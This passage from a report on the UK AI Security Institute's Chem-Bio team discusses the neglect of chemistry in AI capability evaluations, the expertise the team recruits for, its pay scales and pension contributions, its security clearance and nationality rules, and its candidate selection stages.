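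That pattern matters if the wider field shares it. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an online essay by a researcher with a recent doctorate in chemistry, argues that people tend to assume biosecurity work covers chemical security. The essay accepts that the two can share software and methods, but objects to evaluations designed mainly by biologists, which may concentrate on pathogens and lists of named substances. Chemical risk depends on much more than the substance, including how someone makes it, in what quantity and under what conditions. A model that can identify a compound as toxic is therefore very different from one that can plan its synthesis or work out why a reaction failed.

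A reader of the essay replied that biology deserves priority because a pathogen could cause a pandemic, while chemical weapons seemed unable to do comparable harm. The author agreed that pathogens can multiply while chemicals are limited by the amount released, but maintained that chemistry still needs its own tests. The scale of the possible harm is a good reason to spend more on biology, but it doesn't make biological tests informative about chemistry.

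Meta's evaluation clearly shows the imbalance. Its "Chemical & Biological" chapter concentrates on biological agents, and only one of the tests it lists has chemistry in its name. The blog post *Mind the Chemical Gap* makes the same complaint about AI developers and evaluators generally, and presents a report from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) as official confirmation. That support is weak, because the commentary the post cites on this point dates from November 2025, four months before the report came out.

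OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) helps explain why chemical expertise matters. It describes software that plans how to make a molecule and automated laboratories that customers can operate remotely. Together, these could let someone design and produce a complex compound without handling the ingredients, so authorities who monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the activity. The experts also suggested taking some tests of dangerous capabilities that other researchers had proposed for biological models and adapting them for chemistry.

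AISI's April 2024 tests included chemistry questions, and the institute's reason for wanting a virologist applies equally to chemistry. Someone has to judge whether a model's explanation of a failed reaction is sound or merely plausible, and a virologist is unlikely to be the right person.

### What security expertise means

The security knowledge AISI has asked for most often is biosecurity, the prevention of the accidental or deliberate release of dangerous biological agents, though no post in the table is titled "security specialist". The technical lead was expected to have worked at the intersection of biosecurity and AI, while the thresholds scientist needed a strong record in either biosecurity or AI governance. For the virologist, AISI described the skill as applying biosecurity principles to new technologies and reasoning about the practical obstacles an attacker would face. Knowledge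 of biological weapons and the treaty that bans them was desirable.

AISI has asked for experience in chemical security less often. It wanted a workstream lead who had led research on AI and "biological/chemical security". The expression of interest listed chemical security next to biosecurity and was the only advert to mention threat assessment by name. The related work is threat modelling, which means setting out the realistic steps by which someone could use a model to cause harm. This work is closer to an intelligence analyst's than a laboratory scientist's, though AISI did not ask for intelligence analysts.

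AISI welcomes defence experience but does not require it. For the programme manager, it listed research and development in defence or intelligence as one of several suitable backgrounds, along with work at AI companies and biotechnology start-ups. Time at the Ministry of Defence, Dstl or UKHSA was an advantage for the manager and for both scientists AISI sought in August 2026, but the scientists' experience could equally come from a university or a biotechnology company. The workstream lead would have to build relationships with the national security community and needed a record of working with government experts, which a civilian biosecurity researcher could have.

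The engineering lead needed a different kind of security knowledge, about how to protect information. AISI wanted someone who knew how to run engineering work across systems with different levels of classification, and who would extend the team's use of secure computers. Experience with access controls and auditing was a further advantage. An engineer could have these skills without knowing anything about pathogens or nerve agents.

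## Pay, security clearance and selection

AISI often competes for staff with employers who pay more. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's October 2023 report, Hogarth wrote that leading AI companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he concluded. That mission was to build the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. It was enough for some people, and the Taskforce had tripled its research team's capacity since its previous report.

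The Taskforce also tried to match the companies on working conditions. In its first progress report, it said it aimed to give its researchers the same resources for safety work as they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. The AI Security Institute still makes this offer on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, where it promises early access to unreleased models, ample computing power, freedom from product pressure and opportunities to publish. Those opportunities may be rarer in Chem-Bio, where AISI keeps much of its work confidential.

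Geoffrey Irving gave fuller reasons for joining in *Why I joined AISI* (2024). Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought safety research was advancing too slowly compared with AI itself, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. Few senior researchers did technical work close to policy, so he expected to make more difference at AISI than on a company's safety team. All but one of the people he consulted agreed. He had also worried that safety work inside a company could speed up AI development. He didn't discuss pay.

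In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving announced that he was leaving for family reasons, to start a non-profit research organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area. He stood by his reasons for joining and thought working inside government had in many ways become easier. This is useful testimony from someone who was leaving, but he was still recruiting for the institute.

His argument is aimed mainly at AI safety researchers. A university virologist is less likely to be choosing between AISI and OpenAI, and may find AISI's salary attractive.

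### Salaries and the technical allowance

AISI pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a technical allowance, an extra payment for scarce skills. It places these posts outside the government's pay framework for digital, data and technology jobs because, it says, they require deep expertise in frontier AI. It gave the same reason in its advert for a virologist, though applicants did not need to be machine-learning researchers.

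Most offers fall into five levels. The table shows how AISI split each level's pay between base salary and allowance in its October 2025 advert for the thresholds scientist, its July 2026 advert for a programme manager, and its *Expression of Interest – Chem Bio* as of November 2026.

| Level | Total pay | October 2025: base + allowance | Mid-2026: base + allowance | November 2026: base + allowance |
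|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 + £29,280–£39,280 | £39,850 + £25,150–£35,150 | £40,850 + £24,150–£34,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 + £42,505–£52,505 | £47,355 + £37,645–£47,645 | £48,540 + £36,460–£46,460 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 + £49,195–£59,195 | £61,620 + £43,380–£53,380 | £63,165 + £41,835–£51,835 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 + £56,230–£66,230 | £74,605 + £50,395–£60,395 | £76,475 + £48,525–£58,525 |
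| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 + £76,230 | £74,605 + £70,395 | £76,475 + £68,525 |

AISI's employer pension contribution is 28.97% of base salary and doesn't apply to the allowance. In mid-2026 a Level 7 employee received £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base salary and £70,395 in allowance, so the employer contributed about £21,613. Promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 adds at least £10,000 to pay, but the employer's contribution stays the same because both levels have the same base salary.

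AISI's advert for a workstream lead confirms the calculation, giving a contribution of £21,613 on the same base. It also specifies a defined benefit scheme, where the pension depends on salary and length of service. The department therefore pays the £21,613 into the scheme rather than into an account belonging to the employee.

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the Level 3 base salary rose by £5,130, but total pay stayed the same because AISI cut the allowance by the same amount. New recruits gained only through their pensions, into which the employer would pay about £1,486 more a year at a constant contribution rate. AISI was already offering £65,000 to £145,000 in spring 2025, so the range had not changed for about 18 months, while inflation reduced its value. Individual employees may still have received pay rises by moving up within a level or between levels.

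The base salaries AISI published in October 2025 were probably already out of date. Three months earlier, it had advertised the workstream lead post at Level 6 with a base of £71,525, £2,755 more than the October figure for that level. Some of the apparent increase by mid-2026 had therefore happened before October 2025.

AISI later advertised the workstream lead post at £74,605 to £125,000, so a Level 7 specialist could earn £20,000 more than the person co-leading the team. In September 2026 AISI offered its engineering lead a fixed £125,000.

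The allowance makes a large difference by public-sector standards. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post at £45,505 to £51,465 for someone eligible for the stricter of the two clearances that Chem-Bio uses. AISI's lowest total was £13,535 above the top of that range, but its Level 3 salary without the allowance would have been below the bottom. A comparison with an AI company also has to include shares and bonuses, neither of which AISI lists among its benefits.

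In July 2024 AISI wanted engineers to work at least four days a week for at least 12 months, spending part of each week in its London office. By 2026 it was asking for at least nine days a fortnight, with three days a week in London.

### What the two clearances involve

Most of the team's job adverts require a Security Check (SC), Developed Vetting (DV) or both. According to the government's *National security vetting* guidance, SC is for people who need frequent, uncontrolled access to SECRET material. For SC, officials check an applicant's criminal record, credit history and any Security Service (MI5) records. DV is for people who need the same kind of access to TOP SECRET material, and adds a full review of finances, a detailed interview and enquiries with referees.

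The DV interview usually lasts about three hours. UK Security Vetting's guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, lists family background, money, past drug use, general political views and foreign travel among the subjects. The *DV* guidance pack adds health and sexual history, and warns that some people find the interview distressing.

AISI's requirements have varied by post and over time:

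| When advertised | Post | Clearance | Nationality and UK residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Research engineer | None stated in the surviving copy | None stated in the surviving copy |
| About January 2025 | Technical lead | DV | UK nationals only |
| About April 2025 | Scientist or engineer, biological and chemical models | DV | UK nationals only |
| October 2025 | Thresholds scientist | DV | "Largely restricted to UK nationals" |
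| December 2025 | Safeguards researcher | SC; DV if required | At least 2 years' residence for SC |
| 2026 | Workstream lead | SC | Open to UK, Irish and many other nationals; no visa sponsorship |
| July 2026 | Programme manager | SC; possibly DV | Normally 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
| August 2026 | Virologist; biological-models scientist | SC and DV | Normally 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
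| May to October 2026 | Senior software engineer; engineering lead | SC; possibly DV | UK nationals only; normally 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
| November 2026 | Expression of interest | DV | At least 5 of the last 10 years, including 12 consecutive months |

The strictest nationality rule dates from about January 2025, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. The institute limited the technical lead post to UK nationals and required Developed Vetting (DV). The blank entries for 2024 are only weak evidence of looser rules, because that year's advert survives as a job-board copy, which may have left out the requirements.

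The workstream lead's terms are the oddest, because AISI asked for only SC although it required DV for several scientists on the team. Those scientists could therefore have had access to material that their lead could not see. AISI may have taken the wording from a general departmental template, or expected to arrange DV after the appointment.

### Residence and nationality

No single official residence rule explains these differences, and *National security vetting* does not set one. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) gave a range of three to ten years, depending on clearance level, and said that too little UK residence was not necessarily a bar. Both of AISI's DV rules fall within that range. The two years AISI required for SC in December 2025 fall below it, but AISI's careers page gives the same figure, and the Cabinet Office document is eight years old.

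The recruitment firm Green Park has also advertised a government post under the more flexible DV rule, which requires five years' residence in the last ten. The difference between the two rules could decide whether a scientist applies. A virologist who returned to Britain six years ago, after a long research job abroad, clearly meets AISI's November rule but might be put off by its August one, which said that DV "typically" requires around ten years. The word "typically" would have given such a person good reason to ask before giving up.

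The October 2025 advert is misleading on nationality, because *National security vetting* does not limit DV to UK nationals. Vetting officers consider nationality and overseas connections, but UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, updated that month, says "relatively few posts are reserved to UK nationals these days". The civil service decides separately whether to reserve a post. According to the Cabinet Office's *Nationality rules*, about 75% of posts are open to Commonwealth and European Economic Area citizens, and the rest require special allegiance to the state.

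A post can therefore require DV and still be open to foreign nationals. The two scientist posts of August 2026, for a virologist and a biological-models scientist, seem to have been of this kind. AISI did not restrict them to UK nationals, but on both application forms it asked whether candidates were citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. These countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, which may explain the question. AISI advertised the engineering lead job as restricted to UK nationals, but listed Irish, Commonwealth and some European citizens as eligible on the application form.

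### Classified work and a smaller pool

DV allows staff who hold it to use top-secret intelligence about possible attackers when they decide what to test. They can also join classified projects with defence scientists without waiting for someone to prepare a less sensitive version.

But requiring DV leaves AISI with fewer people to choose from. Few researchers know both machine learning and protein science, and a UK-only rule excludes every foreign citizen among them, however long they have lived in Britain. AISI says on its careers page that its technical teams can hire "almost all nationalities" and sponsor visas. Most people who need a visa to move to Britain, though, will not have lived there long enough to qualify for a Chem-Bio post with a residence rule.

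Vetting also takes time, so a company that doesn't require it can hire the same person sooner. UK Security Vetting cannot give applicants an exact timescale, and it advises them not to leave their current job until they have clearance.

AISI could reduce these drawbacks by requiring DV only for posts that involve top-secret material. The team publishes some of its research, and SecureBio specialists have contributed without joining AISI's staff. The December 2025 advert came close to this by requiring SC and a willingness to undergo DV if necessary. By November 2026, however, AISI required DV for "positions in our Chem Bio team" generally. A general requirement makes it easier to move people between projects, which matters in a small team, but AISI will lose some good candidates whose work would never have needed the clearance.

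### How AISI chooses candidates

AISI set out six selection stages for the two scientist posts of August 2026. Candidates first sent a CV and answered short questions, then had a screening interview about their skills, motivation and fit. Next, a take-home exercise tested how well they could apply their expertise, and they discussed it with an AISI specialist in a technical interview. A behavioural interview then assessed communication, judgement and teamwork, and the last stage was a 30-minute conversation with senior leaders.

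The technical interview may be more informative than the exercise. AISI allows applicants to use AI for support but may reject anyone who presents AI-generated ideas as their own. A language model could help a weak candidate write a convincing answer at home, but the candidate would still have to defend it to an expert. The interview also resembles part of the virologist's job, which would include spotting plausible nonsense in models' answers.

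AISI used the same sequence to select the programme manager but tested different things. Applicants wrote a cover note of up to 500 words, and the exercise was about managing a research programme. The behavioural interview focused on priorities and relations with colleagues and partners.

By October 2026 AISI was also telling applicants that it might use AI tools to summarise applications and rank them against the published criteria. In its advert for a senior software engineer, it said that people made every decision and that applicants could object to the use of AI or request a human review. A ranking can still influence which applications a recruiter reads most carefully.

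The leadership posts had shorter processes. Applicants for workstream lead submitted a CV, and shortlisted candidates gave a 30-to-45-minute presentation on their strategy for the team, then answered a panel's questions. For the engineering lead, AISI asked for only a CV and a 45-minute conversation about technology and strategy. AISI also asked on the form whether applicants already worked in government and had passed their probation, so it may have expected some to be civil servants whose work it could check in other ways.
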